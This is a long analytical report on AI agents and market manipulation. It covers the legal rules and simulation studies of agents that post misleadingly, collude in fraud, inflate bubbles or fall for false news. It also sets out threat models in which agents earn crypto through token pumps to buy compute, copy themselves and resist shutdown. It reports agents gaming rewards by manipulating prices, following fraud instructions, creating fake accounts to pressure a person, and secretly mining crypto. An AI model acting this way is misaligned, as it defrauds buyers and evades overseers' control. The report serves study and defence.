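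Failed schemes seldom appear in the record of prosecutions. Lebed made money on all eleven trades in the SEC's order, but the agency had little reason to pursue a trade on which he lost money. The most careful manipulators are missing too. The FBI's operations caught firms that advertised their services and would discuss them on video calls with strangers, and would have been much less likely to catch people who worked only for themselves.

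Politics also affects the number of cases. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2025 Year-End Update* describes how the SEC used its discretion to drop crypto and other cases it had already brought. A fall in prosecutions after that would be weak evidence that manipulation had become rarer.

Prosecuted cases are therefore more useful for showing what is possible than for estimating what an agent should expect to earn. The studies of pump groups give better estimates because they include many pumps that barely moved the price.

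### What the law requires

People can legally praise an asset they own, as Keith Gill openly did with GameStop, and sell it after the price rises. Fraud generally requires a guilty state of mind and a false or misleading statement that would matter to a reasonable buyer. Manipulation can consist of trades alone, and the same trades may be legal or illegal depending on their purpose.

The main US rules and the European Union's rule for crypto differ most in the assets they cover and the state of mind they require.

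| Rule | What it covers | What it forbids | State of mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Securities | Deceptive or manipulative schemes | Intent, or in most courts recklessness |
| Section 17(a)(3) | Offers and sales of securities | Practices that operate as a fraud on buyers | Negligence is enough in a civil case |
| Section 9(a)(2) | Securities | Trading that moves the price or creates apparent activity | A purpose of getting others to trade |
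| Criminal securities fraud | Mainly securities | Schemes to obtain money or property by deception | Intent to defraud |
| Wire fraud | Any money or property | The same, using electronic communications | Intent to defraud |
| Commodity fraud, Rule 180.1 | Commodities, including some crypto | Deception or manipulation | Intent or recklessness |
| EU crypto rules, Article 91 | Crypto-assets on EU trading platforms, or awaiting admission | Misleading trades and statements | For false statements, knew or ought to have known |

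Investigators usually infer intent from timing and from what people wrote or said. Lebed bought hours before he posted and sold the next day. The market makers described their purpose to undercover agents. The Atlas case is harder because the defendants were traders who also had legitimate reasons to buy and sell.

### Memecoins and the European rules

Several of the US rules apply only to securities. Under the usual test, a token is a security if people put money into a shared enterprise and expect to profit from someone else's work. In their February 2025 statement on memecoins, SEC staff took the view that a typical memecoin fails this test because buyers hope to profit from speculation, not from a manager's efforts. Federal securities law therefore doesn't protect buyers of such coins.

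The staff statement has no legal force, and it excludes products that are called memecoins only to avoid regulation. A token that funds an AI agent's trading might count as a security if buyers expect the agent's developers to make them money. The SEC treated NexFundAI as a security in its 2024 suits against ZM Quant and CLS Global, before the staff statement came out.

If Lebed had posted his messages about a typical memecoin, the SEC would probably have had no case under the laws it used against him, because its staff doesn't consider such coins securities. Prosecutors could still have charged him with wire fraud, which doesn't require a security, and the commodities regulator or a state could have sued. But prosecutors would have had to prove that he meant to defraud people, so the SEC staff's view matters most when the evidence of intent is weak.

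The market-abuse rules in the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation cover crypto directly and have applied since 30 December 2024, including to people outside the EU. They forbid spreading misleading information about a token if the person knew, or ought to have known, that it was misleading. They also forbid someone who has already bought a token from giving an opinion on it in the media or online and profiting from the effect on its price, unless they properly disclose the conflict of interest. This second rule describes much of what the Atlas defendants allegedly did, and it applies even if the opinion isn't false.

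The rules cover only tokens that an EU trading platform has admitted or is considering. They would probably not cover a new Pump.fun token that trades only against a liquidity pool, which is the kind of token an unknown agent is most likely to start with.

### Who answers for an agent's posts

Suppose someone gives an AI agent a wallet and tells it only to make money. The agent buys a token, falsely posts that a large company is about to adopt it, and sells to people who believe the post. This is plausible, because agents have learned to post misleadingly in simulated markets. Prosecutors could easily prove the false statement and the profit, but the person who gave the instruction may not have intended fraud. The agent cannot be prosecuted because it is not a legal person.

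The operator is still the most likely defendant. Someone who reads the posts and lets the agent continue knows what it is doing, and ignoring obvious warnings could count as recklessness. If the token is a security, the SEC could sue for negligence alone under section 17(a)(3), one of the provisions it used against ZM Quant. If Truth Terminal's posts had been fraudulent, Andy Ayrey could hardly have claimed ignorance, since he chose which ones to publish. Nik Pash, who left Lobstar Wilde unattended for hours at a time, could have made that claim more plausibly. Even an innocent operator might have to give the money back, because US courts can recover the proceeds of a fraud from people who have no rightful claim to them.

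The developer of a tool used in a fraud can generally be held liable for helping only if they knew about the fraud or, in SEC cases, were reckless. MyTrade's dashboard let clients order fake trading by the day, so its purpose was obvious. A general-purpose language model has many legitimate uses. An agent sold specifically to launch tokens and run viral campaigns falls between the two, and how the developer advertised it would probably matter a great deal.

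The social network is the least likely to be liable, because US law generally protects a site from civil claims over what its users post. That protection doesn't cover federal criminal charges, and it is less certain if the site's own AI model wrote the post.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, worries that nobody will be held responsible when AI systems manipulate markets. The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation* summarises his argument that laws written for people with "discernable bad intentions" are hard to apply to systems that make decisions on their own for reasons nobody can reconstruct. He wants regulators to seek heavier penalties against brokers, asset managers and similar firms for misconduct involving AI, but to be lenient with firms that tried to prevent it. A score based on the criminal sentencing guidelines would help set the penalty.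 Other scholars object that making policy through individual cases is unpredictable, and Lin agrees that regulators should also publish clear guidance.

Other proposals would change the test for liability. In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018), the lawyer Yavar Bathaee suggested a sliding scale on which courts would demand less proof of intent when a person let an opaque system run unsupervised. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that the law should judge AI systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and hold the people and companies behind them responsible. Either approach would stop an operator from escaping liability just by not monitoring the system. But it would also make some people liable for conduct they neither wanted nor foresaw, which is easier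 to justify in a civil case than in a criminal one.

Lin's remedies fit established financial firms best, because those firms have licences to lose and staff to check their software. An agent that trades memecoins from its own wallet doesn't need a broker, so the approaches of Bathaee or of Ayres and Balkin would apply more directly to its operator.

In every prosecution described here, people chose the deceptive method, even where bots carried it out, so none of these cases tests these theories. A language-model agent may leave better evidence than those bots did, because its instructions, drafts and messages are in ordinary words. If the operator kept those records, they could show whether the operator asked for false claims or saw them and did nothing.

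## Experiments with agents that post and agents that trade

A simulation can test whether software will manipulate a market without being told to. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd (2025) gave a program control of its trades and the mood of its social media posts, and rewarded it only for raising the value of its portfolio. The program made more money when it could post, and Byrd concluded that it had learned to manipulate another trader.

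### A trader that set the mood of its posts

The program used reinforcement learning, which means it tried actions and repeated those that raised a reward. About every 30 seconds, it produced two numbers. The first was an order to buy or sell shares, and the program could hold or owe at most 1,000 shares. The second, between –1 and 1, set the mood of a post. The software turned this into words such as "extremely negative" and passed them, along with recent orders, to Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta. Llama wrote the post in the style of an opinionated stock analyst.

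The trading program picked a mood, and Llama wrote posts in that mood. Only the trading program learned from profits, and it never received the posts as input. Nobody told either system to mislead anyone.

Byrd simulated a market by replaying real orders through an artificial exchange. The simulator ran, in sequence, every order that traders had sent to Nasdaq on five days for nine heavily traded securities, including Apple, Nvidia and Tesla. The program's orders joined the same order book, so they could use up the shares on offer and shift the price, but the historical traders could not react to what the program did.

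The potential victim was a second agent, which traded about once a minute. It read a sample of recent posts from its feed, used a classifier to label each one positive, neutral or negative, and bet that the price would follow the prevailing sentiment. Llama had generated more than 500,000 background posts for this feed from the historical orders. Byrd kept the feed offline to avoid accidentally committing securities fraud.

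Byrd ran 180 trials with both agents in the market but no posts from the program, and another 180 in which the program's posts entered the victim's feed. The table also includes earlier tests of each agent alone. All figures are averages across the nine securities.

| Test | Program's daily profit | Victim's daily result |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | $518 | +$10.91 |
| Both trading, no posts | $533 | –$17.30 |
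| Both trading, program posts | $803 | –$19.75 |

With posts, the program made about 50% more than without them, and its average rose for seven of the nine securities.

### Whether the posts earned the money

These profits are in-sample, meaning that the program was trained and tested on the same stretch of trading. In the solo tests, it trained on one hour of trading five times before being tested on it. When it traded a later, unseen half-hour, its average profit fell from $518 to $20. Byrd reports only in-sample results for the posting program, so most of the $803 probably comes from familiarity with that hour, which no real trader could have.

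The results also varied widely, with a standard deviation typically two to three times the average profit. If the 180 trials in each condition were independent, the $270 difference would have a standard error of about $200, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. Comparing the same stock on the same day under both conditions could test the difference more reliably, but Byrd reports no significance test.

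The median profit rose for eight of the nine securities, so typical runs did improve. But profits also changed a lot without any posting. When Byrd only added the second agent to the market, the program's average profit fell from $837 to $437 on Advanced Micro Devices and rose from $164 to $826 on Tesla.

The source of the gain is also unclear. The program made $270 a day more when it posted, while the victim lost only about $2.50 more, on top of the roughly $28 a day it lost just from the program's arrival in the market. Nearly all the extra profit must therefore have come from trades with the replayed orders, or from the paper value of shares the program still held at the end.

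The posts could still have caused this. If they led the victim to push the price up, the program could have sold to the historical buyers at the higher price. With 1,000 shares, an extra 27 cents per share would be enough. But the victim's daily results varied only about a fourteenth as much as the program's, which suggests that the victim traded in much smaller amounts. These securities are also among the most heavily traded in the world. The posting program may instead have happened to learn the hour better. A control in which the program posted to a feed that nobody read would have helped separate the two explanations.

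The replay made profits easier to earn in either case, because the historical orders stayed the same whatever the program did. Real traders who kept losing to it would change their prices or stop trading. The victim also could not learn, so Byrd suggests replacing it with an agent that can, which might start ignoring the feed once the posts became too misleading.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the program manipulated anyone, and the 50% is not a useful estimate of what posting is worth. But it does show how manipulation could arise without anyone intending it. If posts affect prices and training rewards profit, training will favour posts that move prices in the profitable direction, whether or not they are true. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, describes simulations in which reinforcement-learning algorithms learned to collude and even to manipulate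 prices for profit, so the general tendency is not specific to Byrd's set-up.

Byrd presented a later version, *The Accidental Pump and Dump*, at a conference in Singapore in November 2025. The figures above come from the earlier version. "Accidental" in the new title refers to the fact that nobody asked for the manipulation, which makes laws that depend on intent hard to apply.

In the simulation in *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026), agents with assigned roles launched an asset, promoted it and sold out, following a pattern the researchers had set. This cannot show that agents would invent the scheme themselves, but it does test a defence. A gate that checked transactions intervened most strongly on suspected pump and dumps, yet it let most of the events it categorised go ahead. It did not check the agents' messages, where the promotion took place.

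### Ten accounts with one goal

Jonathan Lebed posted under several names because a crowd is more convincing than one enthusiast. An AI system could also run many accounts, and the less direction they needed, the easier this would be.

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) ran 50 language-model agents on a simulated version of X at the University of Southern California. Ten of the agents had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag that no other agent knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users sympathised with the campaign and half opposed it.

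The researchers compared three conditions, with three runs of 50 rounds each. In the first, the ten campaigners knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they met every five rounds to review their results and propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a list of five.

| Measure | Goal only | Names of teammates | Strategy meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
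| Campaigners' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Ordinary users' re-shares per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Ordinary users' comments per campaign post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Campaigners given only a list of their teammates' names supported each other about as much as campaigners that held strategy meetings. Even without the list, most of their re-shares went to teammates, presumably because those accounts were posting the same message. One agent said it re-shared a post because several teammates had already engaged with it.

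Coordination had a smaller effect on ordinary users. They re-shared campaign posts more often as coordination increased, but they did not comment more, and the campaign's audience did not become more varied. Over 80% of sympathetic users adopted the hashtag after seeing no more than ten campaign posts, while opponents were slower. The hashtag percentages in the table appear to include the campaigners' own posts, so they overstate how far the message spread.

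Ballon (2026) reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that the team later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and got consistent results. In the original version, the campaigners made up a fifth of the network, a share no promoter could hope for on X. Buying a token also costs money, unlike using a hashtag, so the speed of adoption is weak evidence of how quickly a token would sell.

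### Agents that colluded in fraud

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) put ten fraudulent agents on a simulated social network with 100 ordinary ones. They told the fraudulent agents to get as many users as possible to transfer money. These agents could post publicly and send private messages, and they started with ready-made posts covering 28 kinds of fraud, from fake investments to fake charities.

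The most successful fraudsters ran on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They defrauded 41% of the ordinary agents when they could share information with each other privately, and 17% when they could not. With the private channel, several fraudsters could work on one target, and 41% of the targets they contacted heard from at least two of them.

Other models defrauded far fewer users. Claude 3.7 Sonnet defrauded 17% and GPT-4o 4%. Claude succeeded in 64% of its private conversations, slightly more than DeepSeek-R1, but it defrauded fewer people because it drew far fewer into those conversations. DeepSeek-R1's agents were much more active in public, writing 1,548 comments to GPT-4o's 193. Each comment made the recommendation system treat a fraudulent post as new.

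Most of the models followed the fraudulent instructions almost every time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused in 0.3% of cases, and only the largest Llama model often chose to do nothing. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The other tests used DeepSeek-V3, a model without R1's extended reasoning, as the fraudster.

| Change to the simulation | Share of ordinary agents defrauded |
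|---|---|
| Ordinary agents run on Qwen-2.5-32B, Qwen-2.5-72B or DeepSeek-V3 | 11%, 4%, 1% |
| 100, 200 or 500 ordinary agents for ten fraudsters | 12%, 7.5%, 1.4% |
| Warning labels on fraudulent posts and chats | 15% before, 10% after |
| A monitor that removes suspicious accounts | 15% before, 3% after |
| All ordinary agents warn each other | 15% before, 2% after |

The same basic set-up produced 11%, 12% and 15% in different tests, so only the large differences in this table mean much. The fraudsters depended on weak victims and lost almost all their success when the victims ran on the same model as they did. The percentages in the second row correspond to about 12, 15 and 7 victims, so ten fraudsters found no more victims among 500 users than among 100.

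None of the victims had real money, and most were copies of a mid-sized model from 2024. A person might be more suspicious than such a model, or lonelier and easier to persuade. The comparison between colluding and separate fraudsters is more useful than the 41% figure because both groups faced the same victims. But it doesn't measure how much collusion would help a token promoter, who needs many buyers at about the same time rather than a series of private transfers.

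### How many agents it takes to disrupt a market

In *WolfSociety*, Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026) simulated an actual pump and dump among agents that talked on a social network and traded in a shared market for 30 days. They counted a run as a collapse if the harmful message spread widely while either the price was severely distorted or trading was very difficult.

In a society of 100 agents, collapse became as likely as not when 4.7% of the agents were harmful, or about five of them. In a society of 2,000, it took only 2.2%, but that was about 44 agents. The researchers summarised the trend as

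critical share ∝ N^(–0.22)

where N is the number of agents in the society. If this holds, a society ten times as large needs a harmful share about 40% smaller but about six times as many harmful agents. A fixed number of them did less damage as the society grew, which agrees with what Ren and colleagues found when they added more users.

Making each agent more conformist changed little, but when messages could reach more agents, it took fewer harmful agents to cause a collapse. This fits the human cases, in which promoters with large audiences moved prices much further than small pump groups did.

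The thresholds depend on how the simulation defines collapse, and the researchers warn against treating them as regulatory limits. The thresholds also measure damage to the market, not the manipulators' profits, and a manipulator would rather sell before a collapse than cause one.

### Token talk on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026 and gave researchers something closer to a natural experiment. People could read it, but only agents were supposed to post. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research institute Simula began collecting its posts within days.

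Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* found that nearly 20% of the posts it analysed concerned cryptocurrency or AI-driven finance, which is close to the share that *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* found. Agents launched coins and promoted them, and some followed a pump-and-dump pattern. Crypto posts and spam became more common after an early period of experimentation.

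It is hard to tell how much of this the agents came up with themselves. Riegler attributes the behaviour of the most manipulative accounts to their owners' instructions, and has compared the site to a sophisticated crypto scam in which people manipulate the bots. Someone who owns a token has a reason to tell an agent to praise it. The analysis doesn't report who bought the coins or what anyone earned, so it doesn't show whether other agents responded by buying.

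Some posts tried to control other agents directly. More than 2% of the content contained instructions hidden in seemingly harmless text. The agents reading posts on a site like this may be able to spend money, and Gautam warned that an agent with access to its owner's wallet could be persuaded to misuse it.

### Bubbles among AI traders

That audience is growing in ordinary finance too. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to trade stocks. The company says more than 150,000 had signed up by late September (Robinhood, 2026). It then announced agents built into its app, and customers can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*).

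Someone hoping to sell an overpriced asset would want to know whether such agents buy things merely because the price is rising. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market that economists had earlier used with human volunteers. Six participants each forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods, and the forecasts determined the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

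The 3 is the asset's average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects interest of 5% per period. The asset is worth 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 63 / 1.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts 200, the price is about 193. High forecasts therefore produce prices almost as high, but because the price comes out a little below the forecast, a bubble needs ever higher forecasts to continue.

The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods in a row. Human volunteers had produced bubbles in five of six markets. When all six participants ran on the same model, o3, o3-mini, Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think produced a bubble in every run, Qwen3-32B produced one in 40% of runs, and the other ten models never did. GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Google's Gemini Flash kept the price at or very near the asset's value of 60.

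Mixing the models made the market unpredictable. Six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own, traded together in 50 runs of the same market. A bubble appeared in 52% of the runs, sometimes after a long quiet period.

The more capable models also followed trends when the other participants did. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, both GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash began by forecasting 60 but stopped because accurate forecasts earned points and 60 was no longer accurate. Gemini 3 Flash predicted the other participants' likely forecasts. It scored 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents in its market, and made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini scored only 320 and made prices somewhat more stable.

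Nobody in this experiment bought or sold anything. A forecaster who joins a bubble only has to be right about the next price, but a buyer also has to find someone to sell to. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) gave agents cash and shares to trade with each other. Each share was worth 14 units throughout, and the agents had the information to calculate this.

In markets of 20 identical agents, the results again depended on the model. DeepSeek-V3 kept the price almost exactly at 14, while GPT-4o Mini's prices were typically off by about 10 units. Llama 3.1 70B did just as badly, but Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the same size, priced the shares almost perfectly. Some markets that mixed two models were nearly as overpriced as markets with only the worse model.

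The agents also kept notes on their plans, and another model scored these notes for twenty kinds of reasoning. During bubbles, the agents more often wrote that the price was too high and that they planned to sell to later buyers, the same bet that members of Telegram pump groups made. Ouyang and Sui enlarged the bubbles with instructions that encouraged this reasoning and shrank them with instructions to focus on value. A broker's default instructions could therefore affect how readily its customers' agents buy when a price is rising.

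In these markets, an agent could work out the correct price from dividends and interest. A memecoin has no such price, so a model that behaved sensibly here might refuse to buy one, or it might do what Gemini 3 Flash did and concentrate on guessing what everyone else would do.

### False news and trading agents

In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about $136 billion within three minutes. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) use this episode to introduce tests of whether trading agents can recognise a false report, even when the source lacks the AP's standing.

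The experiments covered about 10,000 trading decisions on 15 American stocks. The main agent, a simple program built around GPT-4o Mini, read prices and news and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. False news changed its decision in 62% of tests. Attempts to override its instructions, the usual worry in AI security, worked in only 14%. The agent mostly resisted orders to abandon its task, but false news could mislead it while it followed its instructions to act on news.

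How a report was presented mattered more than its content. The same false claim could change every decision or none, depending on whether it looked like credible news. Larger models resisted some kinds of false information, but a plain false claim still changed GPT-4o's decision 93% of the time, and GPT-5 did no better.

The 62% figure overstates how much control an attacker would have. Wang and Saxena counted any change in the action or the number of shares, even one that did not help the attacker. The agent also made each decision in a single step, without checking the story elsewhere. The rate fell to 9% in a system where one agent weighed reports from several others, but it was 74% when agents debated as equals.

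In *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026) also found that the system's design mattered. They fed fabricated posts about Apple to trading systems running on historical data from November 2021. Posts with random moods did little harm. When 30% of the posts a system read were fabricated and negative, a single agent's return for the month fell by 5.6 percentage points. The return fell by 3.2 points for a system with separate analysts for social media, news and company accounts, and by 1.4 points for one with a second coordinator. The study covers one stock in one month, so the ranking of the designs is more believable than the exact size of the drops.

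In Wang and Saxena's tests, a changed decision typically committed $16,000 of the agent's $20,000. If 1% of Robinhood's 150,000 customers with agents used one like this, and all of those agents acted on the same report, they would place orders worth $24 million. If they committed the same share of accounts the size of Robinhood's 2021 median, which was less than $240, the total would be under $300,000. The larger sum could move a small company's share price, and even the smaller one would be large for a typical memecoin pool, but neither would matter much to Apple's share price.

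### From simulated markets to real ones

The tests of AI traders apply best to real markets, because the simulated traders use much the same software as people do. In a live test, Barton and colleagues have already observed the herding that Wang and Saxena worry about. Those agents all ran on one model, so a more varied group would probably act together less often. But many of Robinhood's customers will be choosing from only two companies' models.

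The USC team's results on coordination probably also carry over to real platforms, at least for the agents that post. Re-sharing a teammate's post is no harder on X than in a simulation, unless X suspends the accounts. The simulated users' responses are much less reliable evidence, because language models played the people. None of these experiments measured whether a person would buy a token after reading an agent's posts.

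Hirshleifer, Peng and Wang studied AI-written posts on WallStreetBets, the forum where GameStop's buyers had gathered. They found that the use of AI in posts tended to rise after surges in retail buying, and that higher trading volume and bigger price swings followed. This order suggests that AI-written posts were mostly a response to existing excitement and may have added to it. The study cannot establish this, since a surge of buying could lead to both more AI-written posts and more volatile prices.

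Byrd's experiment is the hardest to apply to attention-driven markets, partly because it used Nasdaq's most traded shares. Thousands of other participants and published accounts anchor the prices of those shares, so a few posts should hardly move them. A memecoin has no such anchor, so a program with the same reward might learn to manipulate its price more easily, although it would have to compete with sniper bots for the profit.

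## What this means for threat models of AI resource acquisition

A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a harm could happen, used to decide what to test and guard against. In threat models of AI, money mostly matters as a way to get computing power. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) lists four abilities that would together let a system spread by itself: making money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime; using it to get more computing power; installing and improving copies of itself on new machines; and changing its approach when a strategy fails. In this threat model, the system doesn't have to escape from its developer, because someone else might leak or steal it.

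Promoting tokens or stocks is one way a system might make the money. How worrying that is depends partly on whose idea it was.

### Whose idea it was

The best-supported case is a person using an agent to manipulate a market. The market makers caught in the FBI's NexFundAI operation sold fake trading carried out by bots, and the Simula researcher Michael Riegler attributed the most manipulative accounts on Moltbook to their owners' instructions. Marino and Juels cite research suggesting that even well-meaning people behave less ethically when an agent acts for them. An outsider can also exploit somebody else's agent. Marino and Juels mention an attack that made AIXBT send away $100,000 in the cryptocurrency ether. In all these examples a person receives the proceeds, so the harm is mostly ordinary fraud and theft, which agents make easier to carry out.

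An agent might also manipulate a market as a shortcut to a goal someone gave it, which researchers call reward hacking. Marino and Juels expect crypto to be a common shortcut because an agent can use it to raise capital, buy services or hire people, whatever its task. The evidence so far comes from simulations and from outside finance. Byrd's trading program made more money when it could post, but the experiment was weak evidence that the posts caused the gain. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts during testing to pressure the maintainer of a real software project. Nobody has publicly documented an agent pumping a token to reach some other goal its operator had set.

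Finally, an agent might want money for aims of its own. In the closest example, Marino and Juels report that researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their agents opening hidden network connections to mine cryptocurrency, though nobody had told it to. Mining turns computing power into money. The case shows that an agent can seek resources unprompted, but not what the agent wanted the money for or whether it had any aim that would have outlasted the training run. Mining also doesn't require an audience, whereas moving an attention-driven market does.

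*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that a person launches and then leaves alone to earn money and copy themselves, either for profit or as an experiment. If the person loses interest, an agent that was working for someone becomes one that seeks money for nobody in particular.

### What crypto adds

Marino and Juels argue that giving agents cryptocurrency creates kinds of harm that ordinary money doesn't. In their main example, an operator tells an agent to grow its crypto however it sees fit. The agent launches a pyramid scheme using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that can hold money and pay it out.

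The first problem with AI agents using smart contracts is autonomy. No bank can block the payments and nobody can delete the contract, so the scheme may keep collecting money after the operator has switched the agent off. The second is anonymity. A wallet address doesn't identify its owner, so investigators may be unable to tell which agent wrote the contract, or whether an agent was involved. The third is automaticity. A smart contract automatically pays anyone who meets its conditions, so strangers can work for the agent without trusting it or knowing what it is.

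They concede that exchanges can identify their customers, that issuers of dollar-pegged tokens can freeze those tokens, and that a public ledger helps investigators as well as criminals. The Ethereum blockchain has also reversed past transactions at least once. They accept that AI agents may turn out to be easier to make safe than they fear, and that critics could call these familiar crypto crimes committed by AI instead of people. They reply that agents can act on a far larger scale than people, make unusual mistakes and pursue money as a means to other goals. These differences are a good reason to expect more harm, but they are less convincing as evidence of a new kind of harm.

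They write that Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer raised the price of SOL by 32%, but they must mean LOBSTAR, since SOL is too widely traded for one such transfer to move it.

Autonomy and automaticity fully apply in attention-driven markets. A memecoin buyer can't reverse a purchase, and an agent can sell tokens to a liquidity pool from any wallet, without a broker. Anonymity is harder to keep, because to draw buyers an agent has to attract followers to an account and tell them which token to look at.

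Juels also co-edited *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a multi-university research group. When IC3 announced the survey in June 2026, it warned that AI could bring new forms of market abuse, including collusion between trading agents. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* also warns of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which nobody can shut down and which may have wallets and social media accounts. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape and copy itself.

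Yet the same survey calls it a misconception that a wallet makes an agent autonomous. It distinguishes the ability to act on one's own judgement, which modern agents already have to a large degree, from the ability to resist being shut down. A wallet provides neither, because it only lets an agent make payments without asking a person each time, which a bank could also arrange. Whoever runs the agent's server can still shut the agent down.

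The two positions are compatible, because the danger comes from combining a wallet with other capabilities. *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes how an agent on a public blockchain could acquire this combination through a series of modest upgrades. If the agent earns money and controls its own spending, its funder can't stop it by withholding funds. If sealed hardware holds its keys, its operator loses another way to halt it. If it can also create keys for offspring, it can pay for itself and reproduce. The paper therefore recommends setting up a way to pause the agent by vote before anyone adds either earning or replication.

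Qu and colleagues express the same progression as two conditions. An agent supports itself when

E[R] ≥ C

where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period and C is what it spends on running the model, renting servers, using tools, paying transaction fees and redoing failed work. But a company can still stop a self-supporting agent by closing the server it runs on. It becomes hard to get rid of only when it can start new copies faster than others take them down. Success in a memecoin market would help an agent meet the first condition and pay for attempts at the second.

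The survey cites tests by Black and colleagues in which models could rent servers and write self-copying programs but couldn't complete every step needed to replicate onto outside machines. Identity checks were a particular obstacle. The tests used models older than the best ones of late 2026, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

### From followers to computing power

Turning attention into computing power takes six steps, each with its own obstacles.

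| Step | Skill required | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Gain an audience | Writing posts that people want to follow, often for months | The social network, the company supplying the model |
| Take a position | Buying early, launching a token or attracting gifts | The launchpad, or a broker if the asset is a stock |
| Draw buyers | Good timing and a story that others repeat | The social network, sceptics who expose the promotion |
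| Sell | Judging how much money the market can pay out | An exchange's staff; in a liquidity pool, nobody |
| Convert | Passing an identity check or finding a seller who takes crypto | Exchanges, issuers of dollar-pegged tokens, courts |
| Spend | Running servers or managing paid helpers | Cloud companies, model companies, the helpers |

A more capable model would do better at some of these steps, such as writing posts and running servers reliably. But drawing buyers depends heavily on luck, as GameStop and GOAT both showed, and no model can extract more money from a pool than the pool contains. An agent can skip two of the steps if strangers send it tokens or trading fees, as happened to Lobstar Wilde.

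Converting crypto into something useful may be easier for an agent than for a human criminal. A person who wants a house or a car usually needs ordinary money, and so must deal with an exchange, but an agent that wants computing power may be able to pay for it in crypto. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to language models for crypto, and note that some cloud companies accept it too. Allen and colleagues point out that US financial rules have mainly applied to businesses that swap crypto for ordinary money, which an agent that only pays other wallets may never use.

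The company that supplies the language model can cut an agent off at any step. But if the agent runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, only the owner of the server can switch the agent off.

### What the money would buy

Rented computing power is often priced by the hour for Nvidia's H100 chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual deals stood at $2.74 per chip per hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses the lower price, with results for the higher one in brackets. Each server has eight chips.

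| Sum | Comparable case | H100 hours | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | What the recipient of Lobstar Wilde's tokens got for them | 14,600 (11,300) | One for 76 days (59 days) |
| $1 million | Somewhat over half of what hackers made from the MALAYSIA token | 365,000 (283,000) | Five for a year (four) |
| $100 million | Slightly less than LIBRA's team withdrew | 36.5 million (28.3 million) | 520 for a year (400) |

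One such server can run a copy of many open-weight models, though the largest need more than one server. So $40,000 would run a fairly capable agent for a couple of months, and $1 million would run a small group of them for a year. A system with $100 million could also train a large model. Meta reported using about 31 million H100 hours to train the biggest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. But a customer who wants hundreds of servers will normally have to negotiate with a supplier, and the supplier will want to know who the customer is.

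An agent could instead pay per use for a model that somebody else runs. At the prices in Barton and colleagues' replay test, $40,000 would buy about 82,000 decisions from Claude Fable 5 or 2 million from Qwen3.7-plus. Which option is cheaper may change quickly. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the price of renting chips and the price of AI tokens (the units of text that companies charge for, not crypto) moved in opposite directions during 2026.

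Staying in operation costs an agent much less than any of these sums. Qu and colleagues mention a system built on the model MiniMax M2.5 that ran for about a dollar an hour in some configurations, or about $8,760 a year. The $17,000 that organisers made from an average pump on Binance and Yobit would cover nearly two years of that, not counting the cost of tools and failed attempts. Even a minor success in these markets could therefore be enough for an agent that only needs to keep running.

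### Compared with work, fraud and theft

An agent that needs money has other options. The evidence on what they pay is patchy, and the theft figure comes from human thieves.

| Source of money | Income | Visibility | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoting tokens | Usually nothing; about $250,000 in three days for Lobstar Wilde | High, since it requires an audience | Poor, because buyers lose money and leave |
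| Paid work | About $200 in a week in one reported case | Low | Good |
| Defrauding individuals | No reliable figure for agents | Low until victims complain | Fair, with new victims |
| Theft | About $2.2 million from the takeover of Andy Ayrey's account | High once the owner notices | Fair, with new targets |

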